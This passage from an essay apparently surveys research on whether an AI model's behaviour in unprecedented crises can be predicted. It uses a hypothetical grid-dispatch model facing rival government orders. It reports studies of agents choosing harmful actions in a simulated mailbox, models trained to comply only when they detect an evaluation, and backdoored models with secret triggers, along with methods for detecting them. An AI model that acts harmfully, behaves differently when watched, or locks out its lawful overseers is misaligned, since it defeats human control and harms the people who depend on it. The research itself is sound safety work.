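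In the last set of experiments, the model worked through a simulated mailbox over several steps. When the prompt included the facts and stated that only the harmful action would save the goal, 45.3 per cent of runs ended in harm. The figure fell to 25.4 per cent when the model had to infer from those facts which action would save the goal, and to 2.8 per cent when it also had to find the facts in its messages.

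The 2.8 per cent figure alone would make the model look safer than the evidence supports, because in 84 per cent of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, usually because it never reached the choice. Only about 13 per cent ended in a refusal, so among the runs that reached a decision, roughly one in six was harmful. (A language model sorted the runs, and one author agreed with it in 25 of the 30 checked.) A more capable agent would presumably reach the decision more often, and we can't tell from the 2.8 per cent what it would then do. Jaipersaud and Creager limit their findings to the one model they tested, which is well behind the best systems of late 2026.

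### When the model's beliefs are the unknown

A model's choices depend on its beliefs about the facts as well as its values. Two models that both defer to the lawful authority will obey different orders if one thinks a council's mandate is valid and the other doesn't. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines whether a single number, the model's degree of belief in an uncertain fact, is enough to predict its decisions.

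Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of cases: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. There were 500 cases of each kind, with 16 questions per case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They estimated the model's belief from its answers to some questions and used it to predict its answers to the others. For the most capable models, R² on the answers they had left out was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9.

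They also described the decision in three ways. They told the model to order a test if the chance of disease was above a third, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet at two to one. These descriptions are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected result, but weaker models treated them differently and were often more reluctant when the decision was a bet. The strongest models were largely consistent. A rule fitted to their decisions under two of the descriptions predicted their decisions under the third, and a rule fitted on two kinds of cases predicted decisions in the remaining kind, with R² between roughly 0.6 and 0.8.

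The trend favours the values view, because it suggests that models become easier to describe with a few stable quantities as they improve. Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend for preferences. But Smolin and Wilder's method requires the model's answers about the case being predicted. To predict whether the model would test a patient, they had to show it that patient's details and ask it a different question about the patient. An operator could do the same on the night of the rival orders by giving a copy of the dispatch model both orders and asking how likely it is that the council's mandate is valid. This might provide a few minutes' warning, but the operator could not do it a year earlier because the orders would not yet exist.

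### Which measurements carry over

Other studies compare many models to test whether those with certain measured values also behave differently elsewhere. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 3,000 dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has overstated the results of an experimental medicine, and reporting this would deprive dying children of treatment. Reporting counts as a win for truthfulness, and staying silent counts as a win for protection. They then rated 16 values for each model from many such contests, using the Elo system from chess, which uses essentially the same formula as Bradley–Terry.

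They then compared the ratings of 28 models with published scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist requests for help with misuse such as cybercrime and biological weapons. None of the dilemmas concerned such misuse. Models that rated privacy (rank correlation 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) or respect (0.40) higher tended to resist better, while those that rated care (−0.48), learning (−0.49) or sustainability (−0.55) higher tended to resist less well. The other ten values had no significant correlation with the scores.

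Surprisingly, care for others is correlated with weaker resistance to misuse. But these correlations are between models, so they suggest which of two models is more likely to help a criminal, not which requests a given model will accept. Several of the 28 models also came from the same families, and a developer who trains hard against misuse may also train hard for privacy, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other.

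Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which values mattered more to them. Both ranked privacy 14th of 16, although it came first in their choices. Each model's stated ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from its choices, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Measuring a model's values in two reasonable ways can therefore lead to opposite predictions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the size of the gap between stated values and choices depends on how researchers ask, and criticise the heavy reliance on questions that force a model to pick one of two options.

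The choice of instrument also determined the outcome in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026). The researchers wanted to predict how risky a model's advice would be when people described real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. They used two instruments: a psychological survey with questions such as how likely one would be to take a skydiving class, and a series of lotteries, such as a choice between a 50 per cent chance of $20 and $8 for certain. They tested 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough to interpret.

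The survey predicted the advice, with models that scored one point higher on its seven-point scale recommending the riskier option about five percentage points more often on average. Lotteries did not predict the advice, although economists often use them because they involve definite choices with definite stakes. Models tended to treat small lotteries as arithmetic problems and choose the option with the higher average payoff. Raising the prizes to $1,000 or more revealed differences between models, but those differences didn't predict the advice either. Fish and colleagues later tested seven newer models, and the five that met their standards roughly followed the trend from the original 29.

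A question about skydiving reveals more about a language model than a question about money, which few people would have expected. Fish and colleagues could discover this only because they had over 500 dilemmas to check both instruments against. Nobody can check an instrument against an unprecedented crisis, so someone who measured the dispatch model's values would have to guess whether the method was more like the survey or the lotteries.

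In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests and had the models play three strategic games in which self-interest conflicts with the interests of others or the environment. The estimates did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to their play in one game kept some predictive value in the other two.

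Besides preferences, the descriptions they fitted to the games included how far ahead a model plans, how much it discounts later consequences, and how often it repeats its last move or acts at random. A model that cares about a shared fishery but looks only one step ahead may exhaust it anyway, and an observer could mistake its short planning for greed. In the grid example, two models with identical values might act differently because only one considers how the ministry will react to being ignored. Anyone predicting a model's response would therefore have to measure how far ahead it plans as well as what it values.

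### Rankings that do not motivate

The experiments so far mostly ask a model to choose or advise, which is fairly close to asking what it prefers. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models rank 72 possible donation recipients. They then tested the models' behaviour in separate conversations, using tasks progressively less like stating a preference.

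When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice matched their ranking almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. However, this question is almost the same as the one used to produce the ranking. The models also refused to give advice more often when it concerned recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. This is stronger evidence that the ranking predicts new choices, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

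The effect nearly vanished when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and said that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, with accuracy in one rising from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. Another model showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, no model showed a detectable effect, although these tests were too small to rule out a weak one.

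Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, followed with a larger test of the same idea. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes, such as saving a thousand people of a certain nationality, for each of seven models. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94.4 per cent of paired choices left out of the fit. They then had each model enter a pretend competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked high and another for one it ranked low. Judges who did not know which was which picked the better entry.

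If the models' preferences had influenced how well they wrote, their entries should have been better when a preferred outcome was at stake. Entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Wider gaps between the two outcomes made no difference. The models wrote no better when they were told they could save a thousand lives than when the competition had nothing at stake.

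The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the entries written that way won 76.8 per cent of the time. Mentioning a sponsor's cause also affected the work when the cause was plainly harmful, of a kind that developers probably train models to avoid. Those entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

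Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking should not count as evidence that a model has goals that motivate it. That seems right, and it makes the strange exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues found somewhat less alarming. But rankings may still predict choices. Someone can prefer one charity to another and write equally good essays for both, especially if they doubt the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

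But the result is a problem for the values view, which says that values determine what a model does, because much of what a model does isn't an explicit choice. Soares's laboratory AI never weighed oversight against speed, because it was solving a scheduling problem. If the dispatch model locks out both authorities while dealing with an unstable command channel, it may likewise never compare "obey the government" with "take control of the grid". Its scores for these two options could be accurate without affecting what it does, much as the scores in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment didn't affect the essays.

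### How far "held out" is from "unprecedented"

Researchers call an example *held out* if they did not use it to fit their formula. Testing on held-out examples guards against a formula that has merely memorised the data, but a held-out example can still be very similar to the examples used in the fit.

| Study | What was new in the test | What the researchers already had |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman, on rankings | The pairing of two outcomes | The model's other choices among the same outcomes |
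| Jaipersaud and Creager | A goal that the fit had not seen in any conflict | The goal's score, and many conflicts in the same format |
| Smolin and Wilder | A new way of describing the decision, or a new subject | The model's answers to other questions about the same case |
| Fish and colleagues | Newly released models | Those models' survey answers, and older models' advice on the same dilemmas |
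| Abels and colleagues | A different game | The rules, and the four things at stake in every game |

In every row, the researchers described the situation and its possible outcomes before making the prediction. In an unprecedented situation, the options themselves may be new. None of the studies tested a prediction about an option the model came up with itself.

A defender of the values view could reply that no situation is new in every respect. The night of the rival orders has no precedent, but hospitals without power, disobeyed courts and threats from ministries all do. If the model's response depends on familiar parts like these, as the additive formula suggests, investigators can score the parts and add them up. This seems to me the best argument for measuring values early, and the results for left-out goals support it. Those results also suggest using the measurements to rank possible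 crises by how dangerous they are, rather than to estimate the chance of defection in any one of them. When stories replaced the bare questions, the ranking partly held, but the probabilities changed enormously.

Adding up the parts works only if the investigator and the model divide the situation into the same parts. Paired questions might correctly show that the dispatch model ranks "taking sole control of the grid" among the worst harms and "holding the last steady value" among the best ways to handle a faulty input. In the lockout, both phrases describe the same act, and the investigator can't tell from the two scores which description the model will use.

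## Whether inspection can separate rules that agree on every past case

Suppose one version of the dispatch model treats any way of shutting out the authorities as disobedience, and another treats only the outright refusal of an order as disobedience. In every test so far, disobeying has meant refusing an order, so the two versions have given the same answers. They would first differ when the command channel becomes unstable. Until then, an operator could not tell from a complete record of past answers which version was running the grid, though someone who looked inside the model might be able to.

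The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that looking inside a model would not help separate rules that agree on every past case. His *Scientific American* article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*.

### A rule with a date in it

Arvan compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules equally well, so Arvan concludes that "no research can ascertain" whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. (The date has passed, which eliminates this particular rule, but one with a later date fits just as well.)

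He applies the argument to interpretability as well as testing. Researchers can study a network in only a tiny share of the situations it could face, and no model has ever had power over humanity. He argues that whatever they find inside the network will fit an infinite number of rules that differ only in situations nobody has examined.

The argument adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence that emeralds are green seems to support equally well that they are grue, which would make the first emerald examined after the date blue. Goodman pointed out that the date in its definition is not a reason to dismiss "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue"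 and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He proposed that we rely on "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions.

Arvan also draws on a related puzzle from Saul Kripke. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 may have been following the rule for addition, or a rule that gives the same sums for those numbers but 5 for anything larger. Kripke wanted to know what makes it true that the person meant addition. A grid operator only needs to know what the model will do with larger numbers, which doesn't require answering Kripke's question.

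Networks also differ from emeralds in a way that helps the operator, because two networks of the same design that would ever respond differently to the same input must already have different weights. A model that will lie once it gains power must already contain something that would respond to signs of power, even if nothing has activated it yet. Arvan chose his two rules to give the same past answers, so those answers cannot separate them, but two networks of the same design that followed the different rules would have different weights. It is hard to work out what that difference implies for situations nobody can yet supply as inputs, and there may be no general shortcut if large networks are computationally irreducible.

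### Whether there being more bad rules makes them likelier

In the journal paper, Arvan makes a stronger claim. He argues that for every good rule that fits the evidence, infinitely many bad rules with a built-in time limit also fit it, and that misalignment is therefore always much more probable than alignment.

This doesn't follow, because infinitely many rules can share a very small probability. Suppose we give the plain rule "tell the truth" a probability of 0.99, the first rule with a hidden exception 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on, halving each time. The exceptions never run out, but their probabilities add up to only 0.01. Arvan is right that past answers cannot improve these odds. By Bayes' rule,

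P(plain rule | evidence) / P(rule with exception | evidence) = P(plain rule) / P(rule with exception),

because both rules give the evidence the same probability. Everything depends on the odds before any answers come in.

Philosophers have found it hard to justify such odds for emeralds, but researchers can partly measure them for networks by training many on ambiguous data and counting how many learn each rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. In some of the training data, particular tokens always played particular roles, so a model could succeed by learning either the general rule or each token's usual role. The researchers then reversed the pairings. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the training pairings had been perfectly consistent, while models trained with a larger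 vocabulary still succeeded. The diversity of the training data therefore affected which of two equally well supported rules a model learned.

### Two world models that agree on every patient

The claim about behaviour is much easier to defend than the claim about inspection. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of it for models that can detect signs that they are being tested. Passing a finite set of tests shows only that such a model complies under those tests, and models that pass the same tests may behave quite differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when it only implied one. He concludes that verifying alignment would require information beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

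*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this problem remains even if the model is honest and we know its goal. The paper's assumptions make prediction easier for the observer. The AI acts as if it has a causal model of the world, and it always takes the action with the best expected result according to that model. The observer knows what result the AI is optimizing for and can measure that result. The AI is also *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its actions in the environment where it learned.

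Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's Z to 1. The table gives two causal models the AI might have, with the results of treatment 0 before the slash and treatment 1 after it.

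| Patient type | Usual Z | Recovers without the second drug (both models) | Recovers with it, model A | Recovers with it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| All patients | – | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

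Without the second drug, the two models agree about every type of patient, so an AI would behave the same way with either one. With the drug, an AI with model A prefers treatment 1 and an AI with model B prefers treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though the AI has no hidden goal and has never deceived anyone.

The dispatch model could be unpredictable for the same reason. Even if the operator knew that the model's only objective was to minimise deaths, the model's choice would depend on its prediction of what would happen if the grid ignored both authorities. If nobody has ever seen a grid do that, the model's past decisions may be consistent with several different predictions.

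### What past behaviour can still rule out

Bellot and colleagues also prove how much the observer can still infer, though Arvan would have us stop here. The advantage of treatment 1 is the share of patients the AI predicts will recover with it minus the share it predicts will recover with treatment 0. Without evidence, this could be anything from −1 to 1. Patients of types 1 and 4 have a Z of 1 anyway, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Type 1 recovers only with treatment 1 and type 4 recovers with either, so together they contribute 0.2 to the advantage. Nobody has observed the remaining 60 per cent of patients when their Z is 1, so they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The advantage must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.8. This range is narrower but includes both positive and negative values, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

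Sometimes the range excludes zero, and the choice is then certain. For this simple kind of outcome, the observer can prove that the AI will not choose treatment 0 exactly when

P(Z = 1 and recovery, with treatment 1) + P(Z = 1 and no recovery, with treatment 0) > 1.

Suppose 90 per cent of patients have a Z of 1 anyway, and these two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. Those patients then contribute 0.4 to the advantage of treatment 1, and the other 10 per cent can reduce it by at most 0.1. The AI must therefore choose treatment 1, even though nobody has watched it treat a population in which everyone has a Z of 1. When the condition fails for both treatments, there are always two causal models that fit all the observed behaviour but lead to opposite choices.

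This guarantee applies to a new situation, but only a mildly new one. Neither probability can exceed the share of patients who had a Z of 1 to begin with, so if the treatments don't affect Z, that share must be more than half. The observer can be certain only about changes that make an already common condition universal. In an unprecedented crisis, the important condition has hardly ever occurred, so the sum on the left is close to zero.

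Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Knowing how common each level of blood pressure is in the new population helps narrow the range of possible decisions, as does watching the AI in several environments.

Weaker assumptions widen the range of possible advantages. If the AI's beliefs can be somewhat inaccurate, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 in the original example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one for at least 90 per cent of patients who recover, the lowest value is −0.64. If the observer can assume nothing about how the AI's actual goal relates to the measured one, the lowest value is −1 and past behaviour is no help. This last case is close to the one Arvan describes.

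Bellot and colleagues attribute all this uncertainty to not knowing the mechanisms inside the AI, and show that knowing even part of the causal structure can narrow the range. Their theorems therefore establish Arvan's claim about behaviour, with exceptions, but do not address his claim about inspection.

### Brackets that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about inspection directly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, as in a correctly written formula. Every acceptable string in the training data satisfied both rules, and every unacceptable string broke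 both. The models saw strings like the first two below in training, but never strings like the last two.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| `())))(` | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| `())(()` | Accept | Reject | No |
| `))(()(` | Accept | Reject | No |

The models had one, two or three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues also varied the number of attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the examples and *weight decay*, a setting that steadily shrinks weights during training unless the examples keep them large. All 270 models got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right, so no one could tell from a test on those strings which rule a model had learned.

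The researchers then gave each model 1,000 strings of the unfamiliar kind. Sixty-six models accepted every one, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 per cent, so they mostly followed the nesting rule, although only three rejected them all. The rest fell in between. As Arvan would expect, some models that were indistinguishable on familiar strings gave nearly opposite answers on new ones.

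### Reading the rule from familiar strings

An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions in the text in proportion to the weight it gives each one. A model can apply the counting rule using only the totals, but to apply the nesting rule it has to find out whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones partway through the string, as they do at the third bracket of `())(()`. Li and colleagues therefore examined the attention of each head at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They marked a head as *hierarchical* if its attention clearly separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point from all other positions, in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

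This reading used only familiar strings, but it predicted how the models would treat new ones. Among the two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head, 96 per cent rejected more than half of the new strings. The method missed about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings, perhaps because they applied the nesting rule in a way that left no such pattern. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

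In a stricter test, the researchers developed their predictors on 150 models and applied them to the other 120. They scored each method by its AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the predictor used | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
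| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had seen similar models before, they could predict a model's rule better from how it was trained than from looking inside it. For models with a combination of depth and weight decay they had not seen, the training settings were almost useless, but attention patterns still predicted the rule fairly well, with an AUC of 0.73. A developer with a new kind of model faces this second situation. At that AUC, given one model that follows the nesting rule and one that doesn't, the method will rank them the wrong way round about a quarter of the time.

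### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether models use hierarchical heads to apply the nesting rule. They made all the heads in a model attend equally to every earlier position, which removes any attention pattern. They found two main types of hierarchical head, one of which always attends to the positions where closing brackets are ahead. Models with heads of this type followed the nesting rule less closely without their attention patterns, as expected if they use the heads to apply it.

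The other type was much more common. On familiar strings, these heads attend to those positions only if closing brackets still outnumber opening brackets at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. The new strings all end with equal numbers, so the heads usually attended to the positions where nothing was wrong. Removing the patterns in models with such heads made the models follow the nesting rule *more* closely, so the heads interfered with the rule even though their presence was evidence that a model had learned it.

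Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they may work on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones. The second explanation fits a detail in their appendix. The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on new strings. When they use behaviour on familiar strings instead, as they did to make the predictions, removing the patterns tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the heads of the common type also changed their behaviour on new strings and consistently attended to the positions where closing brackets were ahead.

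So an investigator might predict correctly what a model will do while being wrong about how it does it. That error would matter to an engineer trying to change the model, since strengthening the common type of head to make it nest more reliably might make it nest less reliably. Experiments on familiar data would do little to reveal this risk, because removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and the size of the drop was only weakly related to the effect on new strings.

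### A leftover rule that waited for new strings

Li and colleagues had designed the experiment to distinguish a counting rule from a nesting rule, but 18 of the models followed a third rule. These models accepted almost any new string that began with an opening bracket and rejected almost any that began with a closing one. They would accept `())(()` and reject `))(()(`, whereas the counting rule would accept both and the nesting rule would reject both.

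These models cannot have used this first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it would have classified only about 75 per cent of them correctly, and the models got at least 99 per cent right. The rule accepts every acceptable string, since all of those start with an opening bracket, but it also accepts about half of the unacceptable ones.

The likely explanation is the order in which the models learned the rules. Checking the first bracket is an easy way to do better than chance, so a model may learn it early. As training continues, the model learns a better rule and how to suppress the old one on the training strings. Nothing in training requires the old machinery to disappear, or to stay suppressed on other kinds of strings. All 18 models had a single layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60 per cent of the models trained that way. With weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded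 machinery, every one-layer model ended up following the counting rule. Many of the models that finally learned to count also seem to have gone through a phase of checking the first bracket.

Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they did not locate the leftover machinery. If it is right, the models had already stored their response to unfamiliar strings and did not have to compute anything new when those strings arrived. The stored response would have been dormant in tests, where a different rule governed the models' behaviour.

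A dispatch model could have a leftover of this kind. Early in training, it might learn to obey whichever order comes first in its context, because the first order is usually the right one. Later it learns to check signatures and legal authority, and the old habit no longer affects any answer. On the night of the rival orders, those checks don't determine which order to obey. The model might then obey the ministry only because its message came first. Neither measuring the model's values nor reading its reasoning in ordinary disputes would reveal this habit.

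### How much of Arvan's argument survives

The bracket experiment shows that inspection can sometimes distinguish rules that agree on every familiar case. Li and colleagues did so with fair accuracy, using only activations from familiar strings. The experiment is also evidence that models are more likely to learn some of the rules that fit the data than others. Infinitely many rules fit the training strings, but 61 of the 90 one-layer models followed the counting rule exactly, and most of the others followed the first-symbol rule.

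Arvan could reply that the prediction rests on the same kind of doubtful assumption. Hierarchical heads went with the nesting rule in the models the researchers had checked, but this evidence fits equally well with a link that holds only until next year. That is true, but the same is true of the evidence that bridges will stand next year. The objection also undermines Arvan's remedy, which is to control AI as we control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. Any evidence that AI systems respond to deterrence would fit equally well with the rule "respond to deterrence until powerful enough to ignore it". If past evidence can justify relying on deterrence, it can also justify relying on inspection.

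A more limited version of the argument still holds when nobody has thought of one of the rules. Li and colleagues knew which two rules they wanted to distinguish, so they knew what to look for in the attention heads. Nobody had thought of the first-symbol rule, and they discovered it only by running the models on new strings, which they could produce in any quantity. If the operator of the dispatch model has not considered that it might follow whichever order comes first, no one will look for signs of that rule.

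The researchers could also observe many models' behaviour on new strings, which is how they learned that hierarchical heads go with the nesting rule. A developer may have only a few models of a given kind, none of which has been through a real constitutional crisis. The dormant rule appeared in ordinary training, without deceptive intent, so Arvan's worry about hidden exceptions does not depend on a scheming model.

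### Attempts on larger models

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues studied 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Each had about 19 million weights, compared with 153,000 in the largest bracket model. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

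The researchers looked for heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. Their figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Finding the head therefore helped predict which rule a model would follow, but far from reliably. All 79 models had essentially the same training settings, so an investigator who knew only those settings could not have told the models apart.

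In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) identified internal variables that Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, used to solve a task, such as deciding whether an item's price falls between two limits. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency sign, and checked whether the model still computed those variables. On the currency test, this check had an AUC of 0.86 for predicting whether the model's answer would be right, against 0.63 for the model's confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten such tests. But it can make each prediction only after the model has processed the new input, so it could give a warning during a crisis but not a year earlier.

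Two other methods look for a hidden response without using the input that triggers it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave each of thousands of copies of a model a secret habit, such as talking about basketball whenever a message began with a certain code. They then used 4,660 copies whose habits they knew to train a small add-on that makes an altered model describe how it has changed. With the add-on, 100 other copies described their secret topics without being shown the code, and the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. Asking the same models 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The add-on worked nearly as well when an invisible character triggered the habit, although its training had included no triggers of that kind.

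This is a very clear case of reading a dormant response from a model's weights before it occurs. But the method depended on thousands of examples with known answers, and nobody could assemble thousands of models with known responses to unprecedented crises. Goel and colleagues also found that the method did not transfer between tasks. An add-on trained for secret topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

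Efforts to find early signs of emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training, have had mixed results. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on particular questions before such training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs. It also found that the apparent immediate cure of misalignment by a few good examples was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses, and disappeared when the researchers equalised the lengths.

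Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) come closest to searching for a rule that nobody has thought of. They train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but has no chance to learn its hidden behavior. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the two models' activations differ most.

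One suspect model, with about 7 billion weights, quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The measured difference was about 200 standard deviations above its usual level on prompts that triggered this behavior, and about 4 on prompts that nearly did. The method also detected political censorship in a Qwen model, which the researchers had not put there. But it works only if some of the prompts are fairly close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately included a few that were.

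For the dispatch model, an operator could include quarrels between managers, disputed wills and contradictory court rulings among the prompts. A large difference on these would suggest that the model handles disputed authority in a way its ordinary work doesn't reveal, but the operator still wouldn't know which side the model would take. And if the trusted model had picked up the same habit, perhaps by training on much the same text, there might be no difference.

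## Whether an early reading survives new context and long reasoning

Some attention heads in the bracket experiment behaved differently on new strings, so their behaviour on familiar strings was a poor guide to their later behaviour. A reading of a language model could go out of date in the same way. Suppose the operator of the dispatch model fits a probe in the spring that separates lawful orders from unlawful ones. By the night of the rival orders, the model has spent hours processing messages from ministers, councillors and lawyers. The probe will help only if the direction it measures still separates lawful from unlawful orders after those messages. Even then, the model may write forty pages of reasoning before it acts and reach a decision that the reading did not predict.

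### A direction for truth that changed sign

A direction in a model's activations can reverse its meaning within a single conversation, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They used yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then fitted a simple classifier to 90 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest.

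To follow the direction through a conversation, they used a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for the answer a to the question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers, then

margin = the sum, over all questions, of φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻).

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound. The question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3, because the classifier now rates the false answer, "Yes", as more factual.

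In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. They then added two sample exchanges, in one of which the model said that all the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the samples. A direction fitted the same way to ethics questions also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that each direction may have tracked the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true or ethical one, rather than truth or ethics itself.

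They therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day versions of the questions included, so that it had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the model was playing the game. Then they replayed two conversations written by other models or people, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin for general science questions roughly held, but the margin for questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative.

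The model's answers changed in a similar pattern:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

This pattern could mislead anyone who relies on a probe. An operator who worried that the probe from the spring was out of date might recheck it during the crisis on a few standard questions, find that it still worked, and trust it on the one subject where its readings had reversed.

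A real conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect, so the reversal did not depend on the conversation being a replay. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the side being argued. In another test, a user told the model at the end of the chakra conversation that it had been under evaluation, and the model's scripted reply criticised its own earlier answers. The margin partly recovered but did not become reliably positive.

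Stories changed the representations much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved them, and a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious moved them somewhat more. The effect seems to depend mainly on whether the text gives the model a part to play or is presented as fiction. Size also seems to matter, because the representations also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version.

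### What the reversal leaves open about values

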